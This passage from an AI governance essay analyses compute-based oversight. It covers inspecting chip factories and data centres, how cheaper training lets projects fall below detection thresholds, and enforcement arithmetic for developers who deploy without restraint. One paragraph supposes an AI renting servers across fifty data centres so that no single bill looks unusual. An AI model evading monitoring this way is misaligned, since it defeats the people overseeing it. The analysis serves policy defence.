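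MIRI would therefore have states restrict chip factories and large data centers, which inspectors can count, rather than wait until AI research is automated. This would prevent many false alarms, since nobody would have to judge what a rival's AI was doing, but it would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for leading systems, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it. The remaining 10 percent could still be enough for a dangerous project. If the world had 20 million such chips, 10 percent would be 2 million, or twenty times the 100,000 required in this example.

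Cheaper training weakens this kind of detection. If the power needed to train the same model falls by a factor of *f* each year, and inspectors can find any site that uses more than 10 megawatts, they lose sight of the project after

*t* = ln(150/10) / ln *f*

years. That is 3.9 years if the requirement halves every year, 2.5 years if it falls to a third, and 1.5 years if it falls to a sixth. Inspectors who learned to find sites of 1 megawatt would gain only another 2.1 years at the middle rate. A patient developer could also use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, or divide the work among several smaller sites, which Wildeford and Delaney expect to become more practical.

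The most advanced projects, however, have been getting larger. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that keeping up with the best models costs 2 to 3.5 times as much every year. Tracking computing power is therefore a fairly good way to find whoever will reach a new ability first, which gives defenders a warning and a head start. It works poorly for projects that get there several years later, because they may be too small to detect.

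Running a finished model takes far less power than training it. A server large enough for Kimi K3 might draw 10 to 15 kilowatts, no more than a few large household appliances. A thousand such servers would use more than 10 megawatts, but if an AI rented them from fifty data centers, no single electricity bill would look unusual. Cloud companies could look for customers with false identities or strange patterns of use, but that is ordinary investigation and doesn't rely on the size of the machines.

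### Enforcement in place of voluntary restraint

Anyone who wants to sabotage, inspect or regulate the twentieth developer already accepts part of the weakest-link view, that the other nineteen cannot make the world safe just by limiting their own systems. But supporters of these plans also think that states can make unrestricted deployments rarer or stop some of them in time. The plans would be pointless if a single such deployment always led to catastrophe and nobody could prevent one.

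The earlier calculation assumed that twenty developers each had a 5 percent chance of deploying without limits, and that one such deployment was certain to cause a catastrophe. The total risk over one period was 64 percent. If enforcement cuts the chance to 0.5 percent for eighteen developers but cannot reach the other two, the risk falls to about 18 percent, and those two account for more than half of it. Enforcement therefore reduces the risk a great deal even with gaps, but beyond some point, reaching the other two developers helps more than writing stricter rules for the eighteen.

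Combining enforcement with a defense that stops nine out of ten unrestricted systems lowers the risk to about 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the same defense alone. These figures assume that enforcement does not itself cause a disaster, such as a nuclear war started by a mistaken attack on a data center.
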